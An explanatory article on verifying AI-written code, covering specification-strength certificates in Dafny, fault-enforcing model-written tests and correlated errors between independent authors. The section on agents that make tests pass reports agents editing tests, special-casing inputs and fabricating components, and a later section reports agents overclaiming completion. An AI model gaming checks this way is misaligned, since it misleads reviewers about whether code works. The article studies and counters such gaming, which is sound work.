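The postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, although the detailed precondition may make the contract look thorough. Dafny accepts the second program. DafnyCert then ran both programs on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1. The original returned 462, counting one new rung at each height from 1 to 462, and the second returned 0.

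DafnyCert finds its second programs with the mutation tool MutDafny, plus nine kinds of change that Silva and colleagues added. It then runs the original and each surviving mutant on up to 200 inputs, so a person doesn't have to sort through the survivors. Any difference in output shows that the two programs are not equivalent.

Those inputs must meet the precondition, and a randomly generated array is very unlikely to be strictly increasing. The tool therefore recognises common preconditions and constructs inputs that satisfy them. When Silva and colleagues turned this feature off, the tool lost every usable input for 346 methods.

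Replacing the whole body of a method with default values, such as 0 or an empty list, was one of the crudest changes but also the most productive. It alone exposed 69% of the 431 weak specifications in a sample. A reviewer can try it by hand in a minute or two.

### Checking the evidence without trusting its author

Silva and colleagues call the evidence a certificate. A certificate of strength contains the harness and any extra proof steps it needs, while a certificate of weakness contains the second program and the input on which its output differs from the original's. A separate program called the validator accepts or rejects both kinds.

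The validator rebuilds the file from the original method and specification, leaving blanks for the certificate's author to fill in. The submitted file must match the rebuilt one byte for byte outside the blanks, so the author can't weaken the specification or change the question. The author also can't fill the blanks with anything that leaves a claim unproved, such as `assume` or an axiom.

The validator then runs Dafny on the file. For a certificate of strength, it also runs the `assert false` check described above. For a certificate of weakness, it confirms that both programs receive the same input, that the input meets the precondition, and that the outputs differ. It checks the precondition by executing it, because Dafny can run out of resources trying to prove even simple facts, such as that a particular list of 100 numbers is sorted.

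The trusted base is therefore Dafny and the validator, plus Dafny's compiler for certificates of weakness. A bug in DafnyCert or a mistake by the Claude agent mentioned earlier could cause a certificate to be missed, but could not make the validator accept a false one. The validator accepted 279 of the agent's 336 certificates at the first attempt, and the agent repaired the others until they passed. The agent's work cost about $90.

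A reviewer can accept a certificate of strength even from an author trying to get a bad program accepted, as long as the reviewer runs the validator on the approved specification. But if that author supplies no certificate of weakness, the reviewer can't conclude anything about the specification, because the author may know of a second program and have good reason to hide it.

### Certificates compared with existing labels

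Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for 3,910 methods, of which 587 had strong specifications and 3,323 had weak ones. DafnyCert produced 3,570 of the certificates (91.3%) automatically. Certification typically took under three seconds for a strong specification and 35 seconds for a weak one.

These totals don't show how often models write weak specifications. VeriEquivBench supplied 3,692 of the methods, and it includes weak specifications on purpose. Zeng and colleagues first had a model turn each problem description into as complete a specification as possible, but those specifications rarely passed the verifier. They then had a model write a program that did verify and labelled its specification the "weak baseline". Silva and colleagues also excluded 2,612 methods that Dafny couldn't verify, which probably removed many of the fuller specifications.

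Comparing the certificates with the specifications' existing labels is more useful. VeriEquivBench has one label per file, so the table includes only its single-method files. The other source, Dafny-Synthesis, contains specifications that models wrote and people labelled one by one.

| Source | Labelled strong | Of these, certified weak | Labelled weak | Of these, certified strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
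| VeriEquivBench, single-method files | 359 | 252 (70.2%) | 1,175 | 88 (7.5%) |
| Dafny-Synthesis | 185 | 19 (10.3%) | 33 | 1 (3.0%) |

The 70.2% comes from cases where a model tried to write a complete specification and the program then passed the verifier. A reviewer who is given a verified program and told that its specification is complete is in much the same position. The models that wrote these specifications date from 2025 or earlier, so the rate may be lower now.

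The labels were unreliable in the other direction too. Two of the researchers inspected 10 of the 88 VeriEquivBench specifications that had been labelled weak but were certified strong, and all 10 matched the problem description. In five of the 10 cases, the specification labelled strong for the same problem had no postcondition. The labels recorded which step of the process had produced each specification, and nobody had assessed the specifications themselves.

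People did better on Dafny-Synthesis, but they still labelled 19 weak specifications strong. Its tasks are simpler, so the gap between 10% and 70% doesn't measure how much better people are than models at judging specifications. In the only disagreement in the other direction, a person labelled a specification weak although it allowed only one output. They were right to reject it, because it described the wrong behaviour.

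The certificates also show that measures requiring less work can mislead. For 324 methods, DafnyCert had a mutation score but couldn't produce a certificate automatically. Among these, 21 weak specifications rejected every mutant, while 61 of the 72 strong ones accepted at least one equivalent mutant. ProofPulse, a tool that counts a specification as strong if its proof uses every line of the program, did so for 393 weak specifications in the full set.

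More computing time would not have helped much with the 72 strong specifications that DafnyCert couldn't certify automatically. Dafny typically stopped within four seconds without verifying the harness, and most of the proofs needed a lemma that refers to itself, which Dafny can't generate. For the weak specifications, the usual obstacle was finding an admissible input on which the two programs differed. All the methods came from benchmark problems, and Silva and colleagues expect industrial code to be harder.

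### Strong specifications of the wrong behaviour

A specification can be certified as strong and still require the wrong thing. Suppose the second `AddMinimumRungs` program had the postcondition `n == 0` instead of `n >= 0`. The program would still verify, and its contract would allow exactly one output for every ladder, so DafnyCert would certify it as strong even though the method is useless.

Zeng and colleagues found a less obvious case in a method called `TournamentBracketCount`. The request was for the number of ways to arrange players in a tournament bracket, but the contract requires 2 to the power of n − 1 for n players, which is the number of possible sets of match results. With four players, there are 24 ways to fill the starting positions, or 3 if only the pairings matter, but the contract requires 8. The specification is strong, and the program passed their equivalence check.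 They caught the mistake by having one model translate the specification back into ordinary language and another compare the translation with the request.

An author can also reach a strong specification by simplifying the task. GPT-5 produced matching programs and specifications for only 2.65% of Zeng and colleagues' newly generated problems, though this was more than any other model they tested. Many of these solutions were simplified programs that didn't do what the user had asked. If developers rewarded a model for certificates of strength, it could learn to simplify tasks more often.

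A specification can also pass the harness by copying the program. The earlier `IsLeap` contract, which repeated the program's faulty formula, would pass at once. Zeng and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model not to use recursive definitions in its specifications, since these often amount to an implementation. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications from existing programs, also measures how tightly a specification describes a program, but acknowledges that this can't recover an intention missing from the code.

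The harness also tests only inputs that the precondition allows, so it would accept the earlier version of `Abs` with `requires x >= 0`, even though that precondition is too narrow.

### Specifications that should stay weak

Many useful specifications are meant to allow more than one output. For example, a server's contract might require only that no reply contain a secret key, which allows countless replies. A certificate of weakness for this contract would be easy to produce and wouldn't indicate a defect. Safety properties, such as never crashing or reading outside an array, also leave a program's result open but are still worth proving. Ma and colleagues tested their generated specifications partly on such properties.

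A specification that is weak by design can still be too weak. The server contract, for example, would also allow a reply containing the key written backwards. To find gaps like this, a reviewer has to think of ways to break the property and test whether the contract forbids them.

Randomised programs need a different approach. DafnyCert assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input, so Silva and colleagues leave out programs that make random choices. A contract for shuffling a deck of cards, for example, has to allow every order, but it can't require every order to be equally likely because it only separates allowed outputs from forbidden ones.

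Even in an ordinary program, a second allowed output may be harmless. `FindFirstOdd`, another method that Zeng and colleagues examined, returns `found`, which says whether an array contains an odd number, and `index`, which gives its position. If there is no odd number, the contract allows any value for `index`. Zeng and colleagues strengthened the contract by requiring `index` to equal the array's length in that case, but a caller that checks `found` first would never use that value. If some of the 19 disagreements in Dafny-Synthesis were of this kind, people's labels were better than the count indicates.

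A certificate of weakness helps with such decisions because it gives the reviewer a specific input and two allowed outputs to compare. The reviewer can also change the harness to ignore differences that don't matter to the user. The contract for `FindEvenNumbers` requires the result to contain every even number in the array and nothing else, but it doesn't specify the order or the number of copies. For [2, 3, 4], it allows [2, 4], [4, 2] and [2, 4, 4]. If the user doesn't care about order, the reviewer can replace `a == b` in the harness with `multiset(a) == multiset(b)`, which ignores order but counts copies. The harness still fails because the contract allows the extra 4, which the user probably would care about.

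Requiring a single output can make a specification too strict. Feng and colleagues' uniqueness test assumes that each problem has only one right answer, and their system became biased toward specifications that allow only one. In 2 of the 188 specifications it generated for VERINA problems, the model added a requirement that wasn't in the request, such as a rule for breaking ties. A program that broke ties differently would have met the request but failed verification.

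## When the same model writes the code and the tests

Only a formal specification can be proved strong, and most AI-written software doesn't have one. Developers check the software with tests instead, and often the model that wrote the code also writes the tests. A test works like a contract for one input, so a set of tests is a partial specification and can fail in the same ways as a formal one.

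Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, reviewed 178 publications. They divide a test into the oracle and a prefix, which sets up the input and calls the program. Many systems show the model the errors from running its tests and let it try again. This helps produce tests that run, but its effect on the oracle's correctness varies between studies.

Most mistakes in model-written tests are in the oracle, the expected result that the code's output is compared with. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write tests from descriptions of programming tasks, then examined the incorrect tests by hand. On six benchmarks, between 80% and 91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected result, and the rest had a bad input. GPT-4.1-nano is a small 2025 model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But the imbalance makes sense,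 because choosing an input takes little work, while finding the right output means solving the task.

### How a bug gets into the expected result

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the number of pages needed to display a list, and the model writes this in Python:

```
def pages(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page + 1
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down. With 10 items per page, the function returns 3 for 25 items, which is right. It also returns 3 for 20 items, which fit on 2 pages. This off-by-one error appears only when the last page is full.

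If the model then writes tests, 25 and 20 are both sensible inputs. The expected result for 20 should come from the request, but a model that works it out from the code gets 3. The table shows four possible tests, using terms from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026).

| Test | Faulty program | Correct program | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
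| `pages(25, 10) == 3` | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| `pages(20, 10) == 3` | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| `pages(20, 10) == 2` | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| `pages(20, 10) == 1` | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

A model can end up with the test that enforces the fault for two reasons. First, it generates text based on what came before, so faulty code earlier in the conversation influences the tests that follow. Second, many test-writing tools keep a test only if it passes on the current code. The test that expects 2 fails, so the tool discards it or asks the model to repair it, and the easiest repair is to change the 2 to a 3.

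Older tools that don't use AI, such as EvoSuite, also record a program's current output as the expected result. They are meant for regression testing, which detects later changes in behaviour. This approach makes sense for code that has worked for years, but not for code a model has just written.

### Tests written after faulty code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) each wrote ten programs for every task in three Python benchmarks. The researchers kept programs that gave wrong outputs without crashing and failed no more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task, they chose the one that failed the fewest.

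In the main comparison, one session contained the task, the faulty program as the model's own earlier answer, and a request for tests. The other was new and contained only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one. Tests from the new sessions detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Every model detected fewer faults when the session included the faulty code, with drops ranging from 8 percentage points (Llama 3.3) to 18 (GPT-4.1-mini).

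The researchers tried giving the models the faulty program in a new session, with and without the task description. They also asked the models to summarise the program before writing tests, to reason step by step, or to question and correct their first set of tests. On average, fault detection was at least 13 points lower with each of these methods than with the description alone. Adding the description to the program improved detection by only about 2 points, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the program once they had it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned its own tests, it wrote 7,789 of them, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but still detected fewer faults.

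Seeing the code apparently helped the models find inputs that trigger faults, but led them to write the wrong expected results. A test triggers a fault if the faulty and correct programs give different outputs on its input, whatever result the test expects. Any test of `pages` with 20 items triggers the fault, but only one that expects 2 detects it. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, even though they detected the most.

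The description didn't have to be precise. When Konstantinou and colleagues used deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions for one benchmark, the models still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than they did with the original description and the code.

Even the better arrangement missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen faults that were hard to detect, and each came from a task the same model had already got wrong, so a new session could misread the description in the same way. All five models were small or inexpensive, so the size of the effect may differ for the strongest models.

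*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) seems to contradict this finding. The researchers took 36 real Java bugs, each with a test that exposed it, removed the assertions that checked the result, and asked GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder to write new ones. 41% of attempts correctly told the buggy version from the fixed one when the models saw only the rest of the test, and 54% did when they also saw the whole buggy class.

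But seeing the class also raised the share of attempts that compiled from 49% to 76%. Among those that compiled, about 83% were right without the class and 70% with it. The class may therefore have helped mainly by supplying the names and types needed to write valid Java. A reviewer can give the test's author those names and types, along with any documentation, without showing the code inside the functions.

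### Tests that keep a bug in place

A fault-enforcing test can cause trouble long after someone accepts it. If a developer corrects `pages`, the test that expects 3 will fail, and the developer will have to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

To see how often this might happen, Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, Python libraries for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They inserted small faults into the changed code and kept only those that the project's existing tests missed but a model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version, with up to six turns to produce one that passed and ran the changed lines.

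| Type of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

An ordinary tool would have discarded all the fault-revealing tests because they fail on the faulty code. They appear in the table only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after the last turn. A reviewer should therefore ask an agent to list every test that failed while it was working and explain how it resolved each failure.

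In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required that error. Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the tests that enforced a fault required an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed one, so tests that require an ordinary call to fail are a good place to start checking.

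The researchers could track 2,480 of the fault-enforcing tests, and they followed these through as many as 49 later changes, inserting each test's fault into every new version. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Almost all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the code containing the fault, and only seven began to reveal it. The projects' own tests caught 36% of these faults at some point in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

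The faults were artificial, and the researchers put them back after every change, so the figures don't measure how long real bugs last. In practice, a user might report the bug and someone might fix it. But the results suggest that when a test enforces a fault, ordinary development rarely corrects the test by accident.

### Why high coverage doesn't expose the problem

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. A single call to `pages` runs all of its code, so any test that calls the function gives 100% coverage, whatever result the test checks for.

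Mutation scores can mislead in the same way. Together, the tests that expect 3 for 25 items and 3 for 20 items reject the mutants that change `+ 1` to `- 1`, remove `+ 1`, or replace `//` with `*`, but they would also reject the correct program. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, average line coverage was between 95% and 99% for every model, with or without the faulty code in the conversation.

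Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, examined 6,066 hard-to-find faults in programs written by the same five models. From a large pool of AI-written tests, they repeatedly picked sets that matched the whole pool's line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. On average, these sets triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on the measure, but detected only 1% to 2%. The faults were harder to find than those in the earlier experiment, which probably explains some of the difference from its 14%.

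Hamidi and colleagues then took the inputs that had triggered faults and had a model write new expected results from the task description, without seeing the code. In the test sets picked by mutation score, fault detection rose by an average of about 7 percentage points. The largest gain was from 1% to 29%, for GPT-5-mini on one benchmark. Detection didn't change in the sets picked by coverage. They explain this by noting that only the expected results had changed, but that was also true of the sets picked by mutation score, so the difference is still puzzling.

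Low coverage is still worth acting on, because no test can detect a fault in code that it never runs.

### Agents that make the tests pass

So far, the model has been trying to do the task and making mistakes. A coding agent that can't pass a test honestly may instead change the test, or write code that works only for that test. If the correct test expects 2 pages for 20 items, for example, an agent could write:

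```
def pages(items, per_page):
    if items == 20 and per_page == 10:
        return 2
    return items // per_page + 1
```

This is called special-casing. The test passes, but the function still returns 4 pages for 30 items when it should return 3.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this behaviour by changing tests to contradict the written task, so that an agent could pass only by violating the description. Agents had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of tasks from real software projects with one altered expected result, but only 2.9% of similarly altered programming puzzles.

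Some agents edited the tests, and others special-cased the inputs. Others wrote code that returned objects that counted as equal to anything, or that counted calls to the function so it could give different answers to the same input. When the researchers gave agents contradictory tests for the software projects, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

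These were 2025 models. More recently, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible puzzles (22%), always by special-casing, while Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. When asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case after all 55 such passes in the study. Asking an agent whether it fitted the code to the tests is therefore worthwhile. However, an agent that had unknowingly copied an off-by-one error into a test would have nothing to disclose, and one trying to get a bad program accepted could lie.

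Agents can also get tests to pass by changing the program's environment. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to set up existing software but wrote their own replacements for missing components. Telling them not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it.

A model can change test files without cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists a case in which an agent had instructions not to modify the tests and created a separate test file to run instead. Adding a test can be harmless, and changing an expected result may correct a mistake. Deleting a failing test or loosening its condition is harder to justify. A reviewer should look at changes to the tests separately from changes to the program and ask for a reason whenever an expected result has changed.

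*TestJack* (2026) recommends checking the program itself for values copied from the tests and for `if` conditions that match the test inputs. Another sign is error handling that turns every failure into the error a test expects. The reviewer can then change a suspicious input slightly and run the program again. Trying 30 items instead of 20 reveals the bug in the special-cased version of `pages`.

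### Deciding when to write tests and who sees them

Tests written before the code can't copy a bug from it. The comparison by Konstantinou and colleagues supports this only indirectly, because it had a model write tests in new sessions for existing programs. It didn't include a case where a model wrote the tests first and then a program to pass them.

That order has its own risk, because a wrong expected result in a test becomes a requirement for the code. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-nano a task description and an input, it gave the correct expected result 72% of the time on one benchmark of simple tasks. An agent that must pass tests with wrong expected results is in the same position as the agents in *ImpossibleBench*, and it may add a bug to pass them.

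Instructions greatly affect how often models pass contradictory tests. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 and o3 only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, both passed more than 85% of a set of puzzles with such tests. Telling them to stop and explain any flawed tests reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On software projects with contradictory tests, letting agents hand the task to a person reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. If the tests come first, the agent writing the code should have a way to dispute them.

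Tests written without seeing the code have the most direct evidence in their favour, and a reviewer can still ask for them after the program is finished. Whoever writes them needs a new session with the request, the function names and the types, but no access to the code files. If one of these tests fails, a person should compare it with the request before anyone repairs it.

*Nexus* uses a related method. A model writes its own version of the program from the description, runs the tests on it and reconsiders any expected result that fails. With GPT-4.1-mini, *Nexus* got 58% of expected results right on a difficult benchmark, compared with 46% for an earlier method. This can catch mistakes in working out an answer, but not a misreading of the description that the model's program and tests share. A different model might misread it the same way.

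Hiding the tests from the model that writes the code prevents it from fitting the code to them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, agents passed almost none of the impossible tasks. This is partly automatic, since an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it can't see. Hiding the tests also made agents less successful on the ordinary tasks. Read-only access restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still write code that special-cased them.

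As with specifications, a reviewer can give the agent some tests and hold back others for the final decision. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* describes a benchmark that does this on 30 systems programming tasks and measures the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. If a program passes nearly all the visible tests but a much smaller share of the hidden ones, the agent may have fitted it to the tests it could see. The hidden tests may also be harder, so the reviewer should look at the failures before concluding that.

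The agent shouldn't get repeated feedback from the hidden tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting agents submit several times with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary software tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

Hiding a test does not correct its expected result. If a model derives the hidden tests from the faulty version of `pages`, the expected result for 20 items will still be 3 pages, and the faulty program will pass. It is therefore best to write the tests without seeing the code and then hide some of them from the implementer.

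Neither precaution works if the same author writes the program and the tests and is trying to get a bad program accepted, because it can omit any test that the program would fail. Hidden tests written by someone else can still miss a fault on one rare input, as specifications can, so the reviewer should also read the program for conditions that the request doesn't explain.

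## Giving the specification to a separate author

Models detected more faults when they wrote tests without seeing the code, and a reviewer can apply the same idea to specifications. One author writes the program, another writes the specification, and the verifier checks the program against the specification. If the authors worked independently, a pass is some evidence that both understood the request, because unrelated mistakes rarely match.

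Suppose a clinical trial is open to patients "over 18". The program's author might write `age > 18` and the specification's author `age >= 18`. The program then fails to verify, because the conditions give different answers for an 18-year-old. A single author would probably have written the same condition in both places.

### What has to be separate

Both authors need to read the user's own words. If a model first turns "over 18" into `age >= 18` and gives that to them, any mistake in the conversion ends up in both the specification and the program, so checking one against the other won't reveal it.

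As with tests, if the specification's author and the implementer are both language models, they need separate sessions, and neither should see the other's work before finishing its own. This is awkward because an implementer normally needs the specification to write invariants and other proof steps. One solution is for the implementer to write the program from the request alone, and for another agent to then add the proof without changing the program.

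Writing two specifications in different notations doesn't make them independent. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an earlier experiment that used three specifications, each in a different specification language. One person had written all three, so their "independence was syntactic only".

The implementer also shouldn't be able to edit the specification or decide that its own work has passed. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most agent systems, the same model does the work, evaluates the result and declares the task finished. On the Skills-Bench benchmark, agents claimed to have completed tasks 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than the official evaluators passed them. The paper proposes that an agent may ask for a task to be marked complete, but that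 only evidence from approved sources can establish that it is.

### Two agents reading the same clinical trials

An experiment in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows how much it matters who reads the source text. The task was to translate clinical trial eligibility criteria, such as limits on age or body mass index, into Dafny. A specifier supplied `MatchSpec`, a predicate (a function that returns true or false), and an implementer wrote a method that had to give the same answer for every patient.

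At first, both agents received the same list of facts extracted from the text. Of 52 documents, 50 passed verification on the first attempt, and the specifications rejected every mutant. These results are not evidence that the facts were right, or that two readers would have extracted the same ones.

Maji then had each agent read the criteria for itself, using 96 documents from Chia, a public collection of trial criteria. Each agent listed the numeric conditions it found, with variable names from a fixed vocabulary. The specifier's conditions, joined by "and", became `MatchSpec`. The implementer saw the names and types of the specifier's variables but not its thresholds, and wrote a method based on its own list. A simplified disagreement looks like this:

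```
predicate MatchSpec(age: int, bmi: real) {
  age >= 18 && bmi < 35.0
}

method CheckEligibility(age: int, bmi: real)
    returns (eligible: bool)
  ensures eligible == MatchSpec(age, bmi)
{
  eligible := age > 18 && bmi < 35.0;
}
```

Dafny rejects the method because it doesn't meet the specification for 18-year-olds. The agents disagreed about whether 18-year-olds were eligible for one of the trials. For another trial, one agent required patients to be at least 18 and the other required them to be under 18.

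Maji tried four pairs of OpenAI models. An agreement means the method verified on the first attempt. The table leaves out documents for which an agent's output was unusable.

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | Contradicted each other | One agent missed conditions | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 91 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 83 |
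| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% | 91 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% | 96 |

Even with the same model in both roles, the agents agreed on fewer than 60% of the documents. Swapping the roles of GPT-4.1-mini and the weaker GPT-4.1-nano changed the agreement rate from 53.0% to 14.3%. As implementer, GPT-4.1-nano found on average 44% of the variables that the specifier had found, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1-mini.

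The specifier was instructed to read the text literally, and the implementer to work out what the trial's designers intended. Swapping the models therefore also changed which instruction each one received. Because the experiment can't separate the two effects, it doesn't establish that the implementer should be the stronger model. The different instructions may also explain some of the contradictions between the newer models, if those models followed them more closely, but Maji did not test this.

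Agreement fell as the criteria became more complicated. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the agents agreed on 78.6% of documents in which the specifier found one to three conditions, 52.8% of those with four to seven, and 15.4% of those with eight or more. A large fall is expected because a single mismatch makes the whole document fail. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of matching, all of them would match 81% of the time with two conditions, 59% with five, and 35% with ten. The observed 15.4% is lower still, but it comes from only 13 documents. For a long specification, a reviewer will learn more by comparing the conditions one at a time than from a single pass or fail.

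Results for individual documents were also unstable. When Maji ran the whole experiment three times, the average rates hardly changed, but 28% to 49% of the documents changed category at least once, depending on the pair of models.

One of the passes was not an agreement at all. GPT-4.1-nano's method contained this line:

```
eligible := MatchSpec(age, bmi);
```

The implementer had called the specifier's predicate, so the postcondition held whatever thresholds the predicate contained. According to a comment in the method, it imposed no restrictions because the text gave no numeric thresholds. Removing this case lowers that pair's agreement from 14.3% to 13.2%. The earlier `IsLeap` example had the same weakness when its program and postcondition shared a helper function. Maji's software found the call by searching for the predicate's name, which would miss a less direct shortcut. Declaring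 the predicate `ghost` is a stronger defence, because Dafny then allows calls to it only in specifications and proofs.

Other passes were weaker evidence than they seemed. In one, the agents agreed on a specification that no patient could meet, and Maji's mutation check caught the error. In another, the agents' lists shared only one variable name, body mass index, because the agents had used different names for the same measure of sleep apnoea.

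The experiment also had no correct answers to compare with, so it could not show which agent, if either, was right when two disagreed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini agreed more often than any other pair, but that may be partly because they misread the text in the same way. Most of the models were small and inexpensive, so the rates may not apply to the strongest systems.

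### What a shared misreading costs

Suppose two authors each misread 10% of requirements. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread 1%. If the second author errs in 60% of the cases where the first does, both will misread 6%. For 1,000 requirements, these invented rates give:

| | Independent mistakes | Correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both authors right | 810 | 860 |
| Only one author wrong | 180 | 80 |
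| Both authors wrong | 10 | 60 |

Assume that when both authors are wrong, they make the same mistake. The independent authors then agree on 820 requirements, of which 10 are wrong, or about 1 in 80. The correlated authors agree on 920, of which 60 are wrong, or about 1 in 15, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a requirement is correct. A reviewer therefore shouldn't choose a pair of authors because they usually agree.

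Even a correlated pair of authors is better than a single author. One author working alone would leave 100 misreadings undetected. An independent second author would expose 90 of them, and a correlated one would expose 40.

### People who worked separately and failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's answer. Such a system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by having 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

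In a million further tests, six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right result more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson calculated how often this would happen if the programs failed independently, by subtracting from 1 the chance that no program fails on a test and the chance that exactly one does. At the programs' actual failure rates, they would have expected only about 126 joint failures.

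Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. In one example, they had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They could do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the others and 0 if it lies at one end. More than one student allowed for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected during an earlier experiment.

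Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had misdescribed the experiment. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

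In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. The agents attempted 69 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed in the main run of a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

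The most common mistake was in computing the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways of measuring an angle that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers after rounding.

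Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the groups averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. A specifier and an implementer can't benefit this way, because two authors can't form a majority when they disagree. A third author could break the tie, but if two of the three have made the same mistake, they will outvote the one who is right.

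### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more choices per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

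More accurate models had more correlated errors. Two models from the same developer shared errors more often, but after accounting for accuracy and other features, the difference was only about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. Switching to another developer's model therefore helps less than one might expect.

Later results support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

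The pattern is similar for code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs from twelve models for 224 programming problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%.

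Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when Nogueira and colleagues asked for an unconventional solution. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, about 72% did. This is discouraging for specifications, because the cases a specification most needs to settle are often edge cases.

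None of these percentages can replace the invented 60% in the calculation above. The 60% is how often the second author errs when the first has erred, while Kim and colleagues measured how often two wrong answers match. But the percentages all suggest that the independent column is too optimistic.

Two authors can also agree for reasons unrelated to the request. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych, 2026), three AI implementers converted 75 pieces of database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. They agreed 83.8% of the time with a detailed specification and 83.1% of the time without any. The specification raised the share of output that loaded without errors from 72.0% to 97.3%. However, in a separate comparison with the original database, only 19 of 42 results were right, whether or not the implementers had the specification.

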